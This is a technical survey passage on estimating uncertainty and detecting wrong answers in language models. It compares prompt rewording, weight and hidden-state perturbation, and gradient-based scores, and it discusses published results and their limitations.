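The best-known method of this kind is SPUQ, short for "sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification", which Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SPUQ*, built for models that provide only text. ChatGPT first writes several paraphrases of the prompt in a single call. Other versions of the method add meaningless tokens such as extra question marks, replace the general instruction that precedes a chat, or change the temperature. The model under test then answers the original prompt and each of the k altered prompts once. Finally, the program computes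 how well the other answers agree with the original answer y₀:

c = Σ wᵢ s(y₀, yᵢ) / Σ wᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, k.

Here s is the similarity between two answers, and the weight wᵢ is the similarity between the altered prompt and the original, so a less similar paraphrase counts for less.

In one example, GPT-3 answered "No" to "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" with a probability of 92%. Jay-Z is older, so the answer is wrong, but resampling would mostly repeat it. Four paraphrases produced two answers of "Yes" and two of "No", each with a probability above 80%. If these four answers are weighted equally, the confidence in the original answer falls to 0.5.

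Gao and colleagues tested SPUQ on GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two versions of Google's PaLM 2, using four sets of questions and one set of news articles to summarize. On the questions, SPUQ's calibration error was on average 50% lower than that of the alternatives, with reductions from 30% to 70% depending on the model and dataset. On ChatGPT's summaries, the error fell from 0.406 with plain resampling to 0.209 with SPUQ. Five altered prompts gave most of the benefit, and paraphrasing beat the other ways of altering the prompt in more than half of the tests.

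Part of this gain probably comes from lowering an overconfident model's confidence on right and wrong answers alike, rather than from detecting errors. Gao and colleagues chose the type of perturbation and the temperature that gave the lowest calibration error on 30 labelled questions. Higher temperatures generally did better, and they lower confidence by making the sampled answers disagree more. SPUQ's confidence also correlated better with accuracy in most tests, so the ranking improved, but the size of that improvement is less clear.

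Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested the effect of rewording questions while keeping the temperature and the number of answers fixed. They took six answers per question from GPT-3.5, either all to one wording or one to each of six wordings. With the varied wordings, the AUROC of semantic entropy rose from 0.756 to 0.803 on trivia questions, but only from 0.602 to 0.620 on questions taken from web searches. Changing the temperature could also raise the AUROC, but it made the answers less accurate, whereas rewording did not.

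Cox and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in answers comes from wording. They represented each answer as a vector and split the total variance into the average variance within a wording and the variance between the averages for different wordings. With six answers per wording, chance alone would make the between-wording share about 17%, even if wording had no effect. On trivia questions it was 34% for the base version of Llama 2 and 38% for the chat version, which had further training on human preferences. Rewording also improved the AUROC much more for the chat model. Cox and colleagues suggest that the extra training makes a model more sensitive to phrasing, but they tested only one pair of models, and the base model's share was already twice that expected by chance.

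In *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024) combined several perturbations and used a classifier to weigh them. Their program paraphrases the prompt by translating it into French and back, reorders sentences, repeats a sentence that contains a name, and removes common words such as "the". It also resamples answers to the unchanged prompt and checks long answers for internal contradictions. In their example, the model has to say which country Normandy is in, given a passage that describes it as a region of France. Repeating a sentence leaves the answer as France, but paraphrasing changes it to Iceland and reordering changes it to Denmark.

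For most of the perturbations, the program counts the distinct meanings among the answers and measures how many words they share. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 graded answers then computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a probability, which serves as the confidence. On trivia questions, the method's AUROC was 0.88 for Llama 2 13B, compared with 0.79 for the best alternative, and 0.96 for GPT-4, compared with 0.94. On summaries from BART, an older model, it was only 0.57.

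The alternatives were not trained on graded answers in this way, so the classifier's advantage may come as much from its training as from the perturbations. On trivia questions, the most important feature for all four models came from ordinary resampling. Sentence order mattered most on one set of reading-comprehension questions. The classifier also worked well across models. When trained on Llama's trivia answers, it had an AUROC of 0.94 on GPT-4's.

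### Ambiguity or ignorance

When a model's answers to rewordings of a question disagree, Gao and colleagues interpret the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty, because a model that has learned the answer should give it however the question is phrased. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, also compare answers to several versions of a question, but they interpret the disagreement as aleatoric uncertainty because they make the versions differently.

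Their method, input clarification ensembling, has a language model write clarifications that each settle an ambiguity. For "Who is the president of this country?", one clarification might be "This country refers to the US." The program adds each clarification c to the question, samples ten answers to each clarified question and groups them by meaning. It then splits the entropy of the pooled answers:

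H[y | x] = I[y ; c | x] + E_c[ H[y | x, c] ].

The same formula separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty for a collection of networks, but here clarifications replace weights and the interpretations of the two terms are reversed. The mutual information is large when the answer depends on which clarification the model receives, so Hou and colleagues interpret it as aleatoric uncertainty from an ambiguous question. They treat the second term, the uncertainty that remains after clarification, as epistemic, which assumes that the question's ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

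The Bush question shows when each interpretation is right. The table gives both terms for three ways of making two versions of it.

| Versions of the question | Answers | Mutual information | Average entropy within a version | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rewordings of "Who was President Bush's vice-president?" that leave both presidents possible | Quayle and Cheney, 50–50 for each wording | 0 | 0.69 | the ambiguous question |
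| Two clarifications, one naming the father and one the son | Quayle for the father, Cheney for the son | 0.69 | 0 | the ambiguous question |
| Two rewordings of "Who was George W. Bush's vice-president?" | Cheney for one wording, Quayle for the other | 0.69 | 0 | the model's unstable knowledge |

The last two rows have the same numbers but call for different responses. With the clarifications, the model gives the correct answer to each, so the system should ask the user which president they meant. With the two rewordings about George W. Bush, only Cheney is correct, so asking the user would not help. We cannot distinguish these cases with the formula alone, because we also need to know whether the versions preserve the original meaning or narrow it.

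Using a language model to paraphrase questions often blurs this distinction. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, argue that a model has to interpret a question to paraphrase it, so its paraphrase tends to reflect only one reading. If every paraphrase of the Bush question named George W. Bush, all the answers would be Cheney and the ambiguity would go undetected. If some named his father, SPUQ would attribute the resulting disagreement to a lack of knowledge.

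Clarification works well only if the clarifying model finds the right ambiguities. Hou and colleagues tried to identify the ambiguous questions in a sample of 200, using GPT-4 to clarify the questions and GPT-3.5 to answer them. The mutual information had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. Its AUROC rose to 0.898 when the dataset's own clarifications replaced GPT-4's. The ambiguities in this dataset are often subtle, and some become apparent only after reading one or more Wikipedia pages.

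Chen and colleagues instead make small changes by fixed rules, such as swapping a word for a dictionary synonym, expanding "who's" to "who is" or adding "Hey so" at the start. They pool the answers and use the eigenvalue sum from the graph of the answers' similarities to detect ambiguous questions. Across four datasets, two of them with images, their method averaged an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.64 for the three groups of models, while the best existing method averaged between 0.57 and 0.59. But on one of the text datasets, it scored only 0.501 for Llama 3.1 and 0.516 for Gemma 3, where guessing would score 0.5.

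They expect answers to an unambiguous question to stay stable under small changes, but GPT-3's answers to the question about Jay-Z varied even though that question has only one reasonable reading. Instability under meaning-preserving changes can therefore indicate ambiguity or ignorance. Ou and colleagues avoid choosing between the two by listing variation in the prompt as a separate source of uncertainty, "input uncertainty". That label is accurate, but a system can't use it to decide whether to look up a fact or ask the user a question.

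### Changing the weights

Altering the weights comes closer to the original idea of epistemic uncertainty as disagreement among networks that fit the same data. In theory, a prediction should average over all possible weights θ, giving more influence to those that the training data D makes more plausible:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ ≈ (1/K) Σ p(y | x, θₖ).

The distribution p(θ | D) is called the posterior. Nobody can compute it for a network with billions of weights, so each method draws its K networks from a simpler distribution, and the uncertainty estimate depends on which distribution it uses.

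Monte Carlo dropout samples different versions of a model by switching off parts of one network. Dropout is a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero at each step, so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same prompt several times, with different units missing in each run. The assumed distribution therefore covers only versions of the trained network with randomly chosen units removed. If the model was trained with dropout, these versions can approximate the posterior.

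*Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) points out that many large models, including the LLaMA models, have no dropout layers. In its experiments, dropping 1% of the outputs in the upper layers of one such model lowered its accuracy on commonsense questions from 70.1% to 67.5%. The altered networks therefore no longer met the condition of fitting the data about as well as the original.

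Deep ensembles avoid this problem by training several complete networks from different random starting points, at several times the cost of the original training. Low-rank adapters make the idea cheaper. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

Wₖ = W + BₖAₖ.

Training a rank-8 adapter for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix adjusts about 65,000 parameters instead of 16.8 million. To build an ensemble, researchers train K adapters from different random starting values and compare the resulting models.

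The assumed distribution puts weight only on these K models, and weights them equally. All of them share the original weights W, so their disagreement mainly reflects what the fine-tuning data did not determine. A misconception from the original training, such as the belief about the Great Wall, could easily remain in every one. In the inventory by Ou and colleagues, dropout, deep ensembles and adapter ensembles all need access to the model's internals and a large amount of computation. They also require training or fine-tuning, so users of most commercial services cannot use them. The Laplace approximation, which builds a distribution around a single trained network, can avoid the repeated training.

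To save compute, Hou and colleagues gave one model five different sets of worked examples in its prompt and treated the results as an ensemble. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty averaged 0.13 for both ambiguous and unambiguous questions. Changing the examples in a prompt does not produce networks that fit the training data in different ways, so there is no reason to expect the formula to separate the two kinds of uncertainty here.

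### Noise in the hidden states

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues get some of the effect of an ensemble from one model by adding noise to its feed-forward blocks while it runs. These blocks are the parts of each layer that process one token's vector at a time. Adding a constant vector to a block's activations has the same effect as changing its biases, which are weights that the block adds to its result, so each noise vector defines a slightly different network. They assume that each chosen bias is uniformly distributed between its trained value and that value plus α, and that every other weight stays fixed.

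For each answer, the program draws one noise vector and adds it at every token in roughly the top third of the layers. The model then writes its answer at a temperature of 0.5. The program groups ten such answers and computes their entropy. These layers share one vector because independent noise in different layers partly cancels out. With Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic problems, the AUROC was 0.765 with no noise, 0.802 with independent noise and 0.827 with shared noise.

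The average AUROC rose for all six models on all three question sets. On trivia questions, the gains ranged from almost nothing for Phi-3 to 0.019 for Mistral. They were generally larger on arithmetic, where an answer takes many steps and small disturbances can accumulate. The noise didn't reduce accuracy in the main case study, and it raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on trivia questions from 0.757 to 0.772.

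Liu, Pourreza and colleagues describe the noise as a way to capture epistemic uncertainty. Their results support the simpler claim that wrong answers are less robust to small internal disturbances. They chose the amount of noise, α, by testing several values on validation questions, so the training data doesn't determine it. With one noise setting for all three question sets, scaled to the size of the activations, the AUROC on arithmetic was 0.799 instead of 0.827. Bounded Gaussian noise worked about as well as uniform noise, and disturbing the attention blocks helped too. If such different distributions over networks give similar results, the method's success probably doesn't depend on matching the true posterior.

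It is also possible to perturb hidden states without generating any more text. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation*, take the hidden states from the last five layers at each token of a finished answer and mix them in random proportions:

h̃ = w₁h₁ + … + w₅h₅, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions. The model's usual output layer converts each mixture into token probabilities. The program averages ten of these predictions and uses the entropy of the average as the token's uncertainty. If the last five layers agree on the next token, mixing them changes the prediction little. A small network trained on labelled errors then turns the sequence of token uncertainties into a score for the whole answer.

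They tested this on Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both images and text, by having it infer people's intentions from social media posts and pairs of shopping products. The new score's AUROC for detecting wrong interpretations was 0.631 on the posts and 0.548 on the products, which is close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.496 and 0.525 and took about six times as long.

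Gao, Hu and colleagues also call their score epistemic, but the calculation doesn't fully justify that label, because the score is based on the total entropy of the averaged predictions, which also includes aleatoric uncertainty.

### When a harmless change changes the answer

All these methods assume that a reliable answer will stay the same after a harmless change, so the change must actually be harmless. The paraphrases of the question about Jay-Z include "Is it likely that…" and "Is it possible that…". Something can be possible and still not happen, so a model could correctly answer these questions differently. SPUQ gives less weight to dissimilar prompts, but two questions can share almost every word and still differ in meaning.

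Pedapati and colleagues checked their perturbations with an entailment classifier and found that the original prompt entailed more than 99% of the altered ones. This is weaker evidence of preserved meaning than it looks, because the test checks entailment in only one direction. A passage entails a shortened version of itself even if the missing sentence contains the answer. The test would therefore miss the kind of omission that had led them to reject paraphrasing by a language model, which sometimes left out parts of the passage.

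Reordering sentences may not be harmless either. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), a model's estimates stayed largely stable under ordinary paraphrases, but not when the order of the evidence changed. The same experiments included changes that should affect the answer, such as omitting or contradicting evidence. These changes are a useful control because a model that gave the same answer whatever the prompt would look perfectly stable.

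Even a harmless change can alter a correct answer. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of arithmetic word problems that differ only in the characters' names or in the format of the numbers, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". It counts a "flip" when a model solves the original but fails on the altered version, with greedy decoding for both. In each flip, a perturbation score would mark the correct original answer as doubtful. The score would be wrong as a prediction about the answer the user received, though some doubt is reasonable, since a model that can solve a problem only when it contains certain names is unreliable on problems of that kind.

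In *Brittlebench* (2026), typing errors and changes in spacing lowered accuracy by several points even for the largest models tested, and commercial frontier models lost about as much as open ones. Some disagreement between answers to the original and altered prompts therefore arises because the altered prompt is harder, and such disagreement is weak evidence about the answer to the original. Paraphrasing by a language model may instead make questions easier by standardizing their wording.

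Like resampling, rewording fails to detect falsehoods that the model has learned. For example, SPUQ would give the imagined model's answer about the Great Wall a confidence of 1. Gao and colleagues tested SPUQ on datasets including TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. GPT-4's calibration error on TruthfulQA was between 0.08 and 0.10, but an average over all the questions doesn't show how many of the misconceptions changed when the questions were reworded.

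## Gradients: sensitivity of the answer to the model's weights

Dropout, adapter ensembles and injected noise run several versions of a model to estimate how much the outputs of plausible networks differ. Gradient methods try to estimate this from a single version. They calculate how much the probability of an answer would change if the weights changed slightly, and they treat a large change as a sign that the answer is unreliable.

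The gradient of a probability p lists, for each weight, the rate at which p changes as that weight changes. If the entry for a weight is 0.3, raising the weight by 0.01 raises p by about 0.003. Backpropagation computes the whole list in one backward pass through the network. Developers use it during training to adjust the weights, but an uncertainty method uses it without changing them.

### From a gradient to a variance

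Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, derive their score from variance instead of entropy. Let p(θ) be the probability that a network with weights θ gives to a particular answer c. Across all the networks that fit the training data, the variance in whether the output is c splits into two terms:

Var[y_c | x] = E_θ[ p(θ)(1 − p(θ)) ] + Var_θ[ p(θ) ].

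As in the entropy version, the first term is aleatoric and the second epistemic. If two networks both give Quayle a probability of 0.5, the aleatoric term is 0.25 and the epistemic term is 0. If one network gives a birth year a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0, the values are reversed.

To estimate the epistemic part from one network, Grünefeld and colleagues start at the trained weights θ* and approximate p by a straight line, which mathematicians call a first-order Taylor expansion:

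p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*).

Here g is the gradient of p at θ*, and gᵀ(θ − θ*) multiplies the change in each weight by its entry in the gradient and adds up the results. Since p(θ*) is a constant, it contributes nothing to the variance, which leaves

Var_θ[ p(θ) ] ≈ gᵀΣg.

The matrix Σ is the covariance of the weights. Its diagonal holds the variance of each weight across the plausible networks, and its other entries show which weights vary together. Suppose a network has two independent weights with variances of 0.04 and 0.01, and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1). The variance of p is 0.3² × 0.04 + 0.1² × 0.01 = 0.0037, so p typically varies by about 0.06 across the plausible networks. Statisticians call this calculation the delta method.

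For a model with 7 billion weights, Σ has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to compute. Grünefeld and colleagues therefore assume that all weights vary independently and by the same amount, so that Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The estimate becomes σ²‖g‖², where ‖g‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the gradient. Because σ² multiplies every score from a given model equally, it doesn't affect the ranking, so they set it to 1. This leaves the squared gradient norm, ‖g‖², as the epistemic estimate.

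The same expansion, applied to p(1 − p), gives the aleatoric estimate p(θ*)(1 − p(θ*)). This step assumes that the trained network's prediction equals the average prediction of all plausible networks. Grünefeld and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is incorrect in practice, but the standard ways of splitting uncertainty rely on it too.

For an answer of T tokens, they work with the mean of the token probabilities, since the product would shrink as answers get longer. If gₜ is the gradient of the probability of token t, the two estimates are

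epistemic = ‖(1/T) Σ gₜ‖² and aleatoric = (1/T) Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ).

Averaging the gradients before squaring accounts for tokens that depend on the same weights. If two tokens both have the gradient (1, 0), the epistemic estimate is 1. If their gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), it is 0, because any change that makes one token more probable makes the other less probable and leaves the mean unchanged. An answer can therefore score 0 even when both its tokens are sensitive to the weights.

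Averaging also dilutes the effect of a single uncertain token, as it does in perplexity. If a sentence has nineteen tokens with probability 0.99 and a date with probability 0.1, the aleatoric estimate is 0.014, compared with 0.010 if the date also had probability 0.99.

### A model with one weight

A simple example is a logistic model with one weight w and an input of 1, which gives p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The derivative of p with respect to w is p(1 − p), which is also the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty.

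| Probability of the answer | Gradient and aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate (squared gradient) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0081 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.000001 |

The logistic curve is steepest at p = 0.5 and almost flat near 0 and 1, so a confident answer has a tiny gradient whether or not it is true. If the imagined model gives both the Great Wall and Paris a probability of 0.999, the epistemic estimate is one millionth for each.

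A large network has more room to differ from this pattern, but not unlimited room. With two possible answers, p is a logistic function of the difference z between their logits, and

‖g‖² = p²(1 − p)² ‖∇z‖²,

where ∇z is the gradient of z. The length of ∇z can carry information that p does not. At p = 0.99, however, the factor in front is about 640 times smaller than at p = 0.5, so ∇z would have to be 25 times as long to make up for it.

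The low score for a confident falsehood may correctly estimate the disagreement among plausible networks, since they may all have learned the same misconception. In other cases the straight-line approximation misses real disagreement. Suppose the plausible values of w have a mean of 4.6 and a standard deviation of 3. At the mean, p is 0.99. Two standard deviations lower, p is 0.20, but the straight-line approximation gives 0.93.

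The scores in the table are also the same for probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99, so if a model samples "Glasgow" with a probability of 0.01, it looks as certain as "Edinburgh" would at 0.99. Treating each answer to the four test questions as a single token, the aleatoric estimate is about 0 for Paris and the Great Wall, 0.09 for a birth year with a probability of 0.10, and 0.25 for either vice-president. The correct answer about the vice-president gets the highest estimate of the four, and the AUROC is 0.375, compared with 0.625 for entropy.

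In the one-weight model, the epistemic estimate is the square of the aleatoric one, so both rank answers identically. An even split gets the highest epistemic score whether it comes from an unclear question or from missing knowledge. In a real network, the estimates can separate these two causes only through ∇z.

### Estimating the covariance with the Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation keeps the formula gᵀΣg but estimates Σ from the curvature of the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. If the loss rises steeply when a weight moves away from its trained value, the data determines that weight precisely and its variance is small. If the loss stays flat, many values fit the data about equally well and the variance is large. In the version set out in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026),

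Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹,

where F is the Fisher information, a measure of curvature computed from gradients on data, and λ expresses a prior belief that weights are close to zero.

Suppose a model uses one weight only for questions about a common topic, with 100 training examples, and another weight only for questions about a rare topic, with four. Every example has an input of 1 and a predicted probability of 0.5, so each adds 0.25 to the curvature. With λ = 1, the variances are 1/26 for the common topic's weight and 1/2 for the rare topic's weight. For a new answer with p = 0.5, the Laplace estimate of epistemic uncertainty is 0.0024 on the common topic and 0.031 on the rare one, 13 times as high. The squared gradient norm is 0.0625 for both. The identity assumption therefore ignores how much training data bears on a question, which epistemic uncertainty should reflect.

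The full curvature matrix is as large as Σ, so users of the Laplace approximation have to simplify it. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes a low-rank adapter in the usual way, then estimates the curvature for only the adapter's weights, approximating each layer's curvature by a product of two smaller matrices. This used 1–5% more memory than fine-tuning alone and improved calibration. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that even these smaller matrices take a lot of memory and that the method needs a backward pass for every new prediction. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) estimates the curvature of a fixed model without training an adapter.

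People who fine-tune an adapter have its training data, so they can compute the curvature for its weights. The original training data of a large model is rarely public, even when the weights are. Anyone who wants the curvature for the original weights has to use other text and hope it resembles the training data.

### The case for the identity

Grünefeld and colleagues argue that using curvature estimated from the wrong data can be worse than using no curvature. They trained small classifiers on two-dimensional problems that were symmetric from top to bottom, then estimated the curvature from only the top or bottom half of the data. In a problem with concentric rings, the average uncertainty should be the same in both halves. The ratio of top to bottom was 1.06 with the identity matrix in place of the curvature, 0.05 with curvature from the top half, and 19.1 with curvature from the bottom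 half. Each partial estimate made the model look more certain in the half it came from.

They repeated the test on DistilBERT, a small language model, which they fine-tuned to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories. The reference was a curvature estimate from posts on four broad subjects: science, computers, recreation, and politics and religion. Uncertainty scores computed with the identity had a rank correlation of 0.979 with the reference scores, while those computed from posts on a single subject had correlations between 0.920 and 0.962. A representative sample of all four subjects did slightly better than the identity, at 0.984. So the experiment supports using the identity when only unrepresentative data is available, but not when representative data is.

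Their other main argument is that in large networks, Σ is almost the identity in most directions, because the curvature is high in a few directions and close to zero in nearly all the rest. With λ = 1, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 has a variance of 0.999, and a direction with no curvature has a variance of 1. They add that researchers have used the identity successfully in related tasks, such as tracing a prediction back to the training examples that influenced it.

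Where the gradient points matters more than how many directions the identity gets nearly right. A direction with a curvature of 1,000 has a variance of only 0.001, so the identity, which assumes a variance of 1, overstates its contribution a thousandfold. The Fisher information comes from gradients on the training data, so a question similar to that data will probably have a gradient that lies largely in these high-curvature directions. The identity could therefore give a poor estimate for familiar questions even if it is nearly right for almost every direction.

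### Validation on small networks

For small networks, the estimate can be checked directly. Grünefeld and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw many sets of weights from the posterior, and computed the variance of p across them. On six classification problems, the rank correlation between this variance and the squared gradient norm ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. It was highest on a problem where a straight line separates the classes, and lowest on a two-class version of the rings problem.

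The Laplace approximation did barely better on the two-class problems, with a correlation of 0.46 on the rings. Grünefeld and colleagues conclude that curvature matters little in classification because the logistic curve flattens, which hides differences between weights. If they are right, much of the agreement with the Monte Carlo results may come from the factor p(1 − p), which is large near the boundary between classes regardless of the covariance.

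Regression, where a network predicts a number instead of a probability, doesn't have that flattening, and the identity assumption can fail. On a nonlinear problem with 97 weights, where the highest curvature was about 15,000 times the lowest, the squared gradient norm had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the Monte Carlo variance, compared with 0.97 for the Laplace approximation. On a linear problem with two weights, where the curvature ratio was 3.2, both methods had correlations of at least 0.99.

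To test the argument about size, they trained networks with between 12 and about a million weights on the rings problem. The rank correlation started at 0.97, fell as low as 0.66 at intermediate sizes and recovered to 0.87 for the largest network. In a second series, with up to 67 million weights (language models have billions), it stayed at 0.96 or above. Monte Carlo was too slow for networks of that size, so they compared against a simpler approximation that treats the weights as independent, which makes the test easier for a method that also assumes independence. The linear correlation in that series rose from 0.64 to 0.79 and then fell to 0.70 for the largest network, so the evidence for steady improvement with size is mixed.

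### Results on language models

Grünefeld and colleagues then tested whether the estimates predict wrong answers. They ran Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4 on the question sets TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. For each score, they trained a logistic regression on graded answers to predict whether an answer was correct. The combined version used both the epistemic and aleatoric estimates. The table gives the average AUROC over the four models.

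| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Plain entropy | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic estimate | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Combined estimate | 0.61 | 0.63 |

On TriviaQA, the epistemic estimate was barely better than guessing, and P(True), the model's judgement of its own answer, was clearly the best. On TruthfulQA, the combined estimate was the best. Grünefeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of question. A model can memorize a wrong trivia fact as firmly as a right one. A TruthfulQA question such as "What happens if you eat watermelon seeds?" has a popular false answer and several acceptable true ones, so the model is more likely to divide its probability among them. This explanation fits the one-weight example, since the estimates can detect a misconception only if the model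 also gives some probability to the alternatives.

Most of the combined estimate's success comes from the aleatoric part, which requires only token probabilities and no gradient. Adding the gradient raised the average AUROC from 0.60 to 0.63 on TruthfulQA, which was statistically significant, and by 0.01 on TriviaQA, which was not. Results differed greatly between models. For Phi-4, the epistemic estimate alone scored 0.63 on TruthfulQA and 0.42 on TriviaQA. For Llama 3.2 on TruthfulQA, the aleatoric estimate alone scored 0.69, and adding the gradient lowered this to 0.68.

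The figures for semantic entropy are surprisingly low. It averaged 0.790 in Farquhar and colleagues' study, which also included trivia questions but used different models. The comparison in the table may therefore reflect this particular set-up as much as the relative merits of the methods.

Grünefeld and colleagues report that the gradient norm was 46 to 107 times faster than the alternatives. Once the model has produced its answer, the gradient norm takes one backward pass, whereas the entropy methods generated ten more answers and P(True) generated five. On an Nvidia H100, the gradient norm took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds per answer and semantic entropy took 5 to 11 seconds. The gradient norm was weakly correlated with P(True), at about −0.2, so a system that has enough compute to run both might gain from combining them.

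A threshold or classifier built for one model does not work on another. When Grünefeld and colleagues trained the logistic regression on three models and tested it on the fourth, the epistemic estimate averaged an AUROC of 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. Each model has its own unknown σ², and dividing by the squared size of the weights to correct for scale did not help.

For Phi-4 on TruthfulQA, the AUROC was 0.63 with a classifier trained on Phi-4's own answers and 0.37 with one trained on the other models' answers. The second classifier treated a large gradient as a sign of a correct answer, but for Phi-4 a large gradient indicated a wrong one. One possible cause is that pooling models with different scales confuses differences between models with differences between answers. The method needs graded answers from each new model, and Grünefeld and colleagues say that the results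 vary too much to judge individual answers reliably.

### Noise, inputs and hidden states

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026) focus on confident errors in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*. They suppose that a model learns a true fact from many contexts, so many weights support it and small changes to them have little effect on it. A false answer memorized from a few noisy examples should depend on more precise weight values. They describe facts as lying in flat regions of the loss and stubborn errors as lying in sharp ones.

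Their score uses the gradient of the loss −ln p of the model's own answer, taken with respect to the weights of the last layer. The loss covers only the tokens of a name in the answer, such as "Christopher Nolan" in "Inception was directed by Christopher Nolan". The program computes this gradient twice, once normally and once after adding random noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens as they enter the network. The score is

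S = ‖g_clean‖ × (1 − cos(g_clean, g_noisy)).

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An answer scores high when its gradient is large and noise changes the gradient's direction.

To test this on confident errors, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question and kept only questions with highly consistent answers. Across three question sets and two Llama models, their score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78, compared with 0.58 to 0.71 for semantic entropy. The advantage was small on trivia questions with Llama 2 (0.698 versus 0.687) and large on questions about Wikipedia passages with Llama 3 (0.782 versus 0.592). This is some of the better evidence that a method can detect errors that resampling misses.

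The theory behind the score is weaker than the results. The proof linking noisy gradients to sharpness assumes that the clean gradient is zero, but the formula multiplies by the size of the clean gradient, so under that assumption every score would be zero. Liew and colleagues also measured curvature directly and found that the highest curvature was on average 2.5 times greater for stubborn errors than for facts. They warn, however, that a model may memorize rare true facts in the same brittle way. If it had learned the painter's birth year from a single document, the correct year might look like an error. They consider doubting such facts desirable in high-stakes uses, but it would make the score least helpful on obscure subjects, where users have the most trouble checking answers themselves.

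Other methods differentiate with respect to the input instead of the weights. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the prompt and response and measures how much each generated token's probability varies. For small noise with variance σ², the delta method approximates the variance of a token's log-probability as σ² times the squared norm of its gradient with respect to the embeddings. The identity covariance is exact here because the experimenter chooses the noise, but the result measures sensitivity to the text, not uncertainty about the weights.

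Random changes to an embedding need not correspond to any change in wording that a person would make. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* addresses this with SemGrad, which identifies the embeddings that best capture the prompt's meaning and takes the gradient with respect to them. This relies on the same premise as rewording the prompt. A variant, HybridGrad, combines this gradient with the gradient with respect to the weights. Both methods did especially well on questions with several valid answers. The squared norm of the weight gradient is most misleading on these questions, because an even split between two correct answers puts p at 1/2, where the logistic curve is steepest.

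### Learning from the pattern of gradients

*Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses the direction of a gradient rather than its length. It takes the loss of a fixed reply, such as "Sure" or "Unfortunately", rather than of the model's own answer, and computes the gradient with respect to certain weights in the feed-forward block of each layer. It then compares this gradient with the average gradients for questions that the model answered correctly, answered incorrectly or declined to answer. A small trained network turns the similarities into a prediction.

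Across eleven models and four question sets, the score separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.86. It was much better at predicting whether the model would decline to answer (0.97 to 0.99), as expected given that "Unfortunately" is one of the fixed replies. Because the gradient depends on the question and not on the answer, the score measures uncertainty about the question and cannot be used to compare two answers to it.

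Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, also differentiate with respect to weights in the feed-forward blocks, but they count how many independent directions the gradient occupies. One version differentiates the entropy of the next token before the model answers, and the other differentiates the loss of the finished answer. For the finished answer, the count is the stable rank,

(λ₁² + … + λₙ²) / λ₁²,

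where λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₙ are the singular values of a matrix derived from the gradient, which give its strength in each direction. Singular values of 1, 1 and 0 give a stable rank of 2, and values of 1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.02. The program divides this by the stable rank of the hidden states, which makes the measure less dependent on the length of the prompt, and a trained classifier combines the ratios from all layers.

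With Llama 3.1 8B, the version that runs before the answer had an AUROC of 0.895 on trivia questions, compared with 0.774 for the version that uses the finished answer. On competition mathematics, the version that uses the finished answer did better, with 0.962 compared with 0.841. A mathematical solution has many steps that can go wrong, and the entropy of its first token contains little information about them. A classifier trained on the hidden states themselves scored 0.855 on trivia and 0.607 on mathematics.

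Wang and colleagues interpret the gradient as an estimate of the knowledge that the model would have to acquire to answer the question. That is doubtful, because the gradient is computed from the model's own answer, not the correct one. It shows how to make the model more likely to repeat that answer, even if it is false. The classifier is trained to relate gradients to correctness using graded examples. *Grad Detect* also depends on graded examples, so its AUROCs and those of *GRADE* are not directly comparable with those of scores that need no such training.

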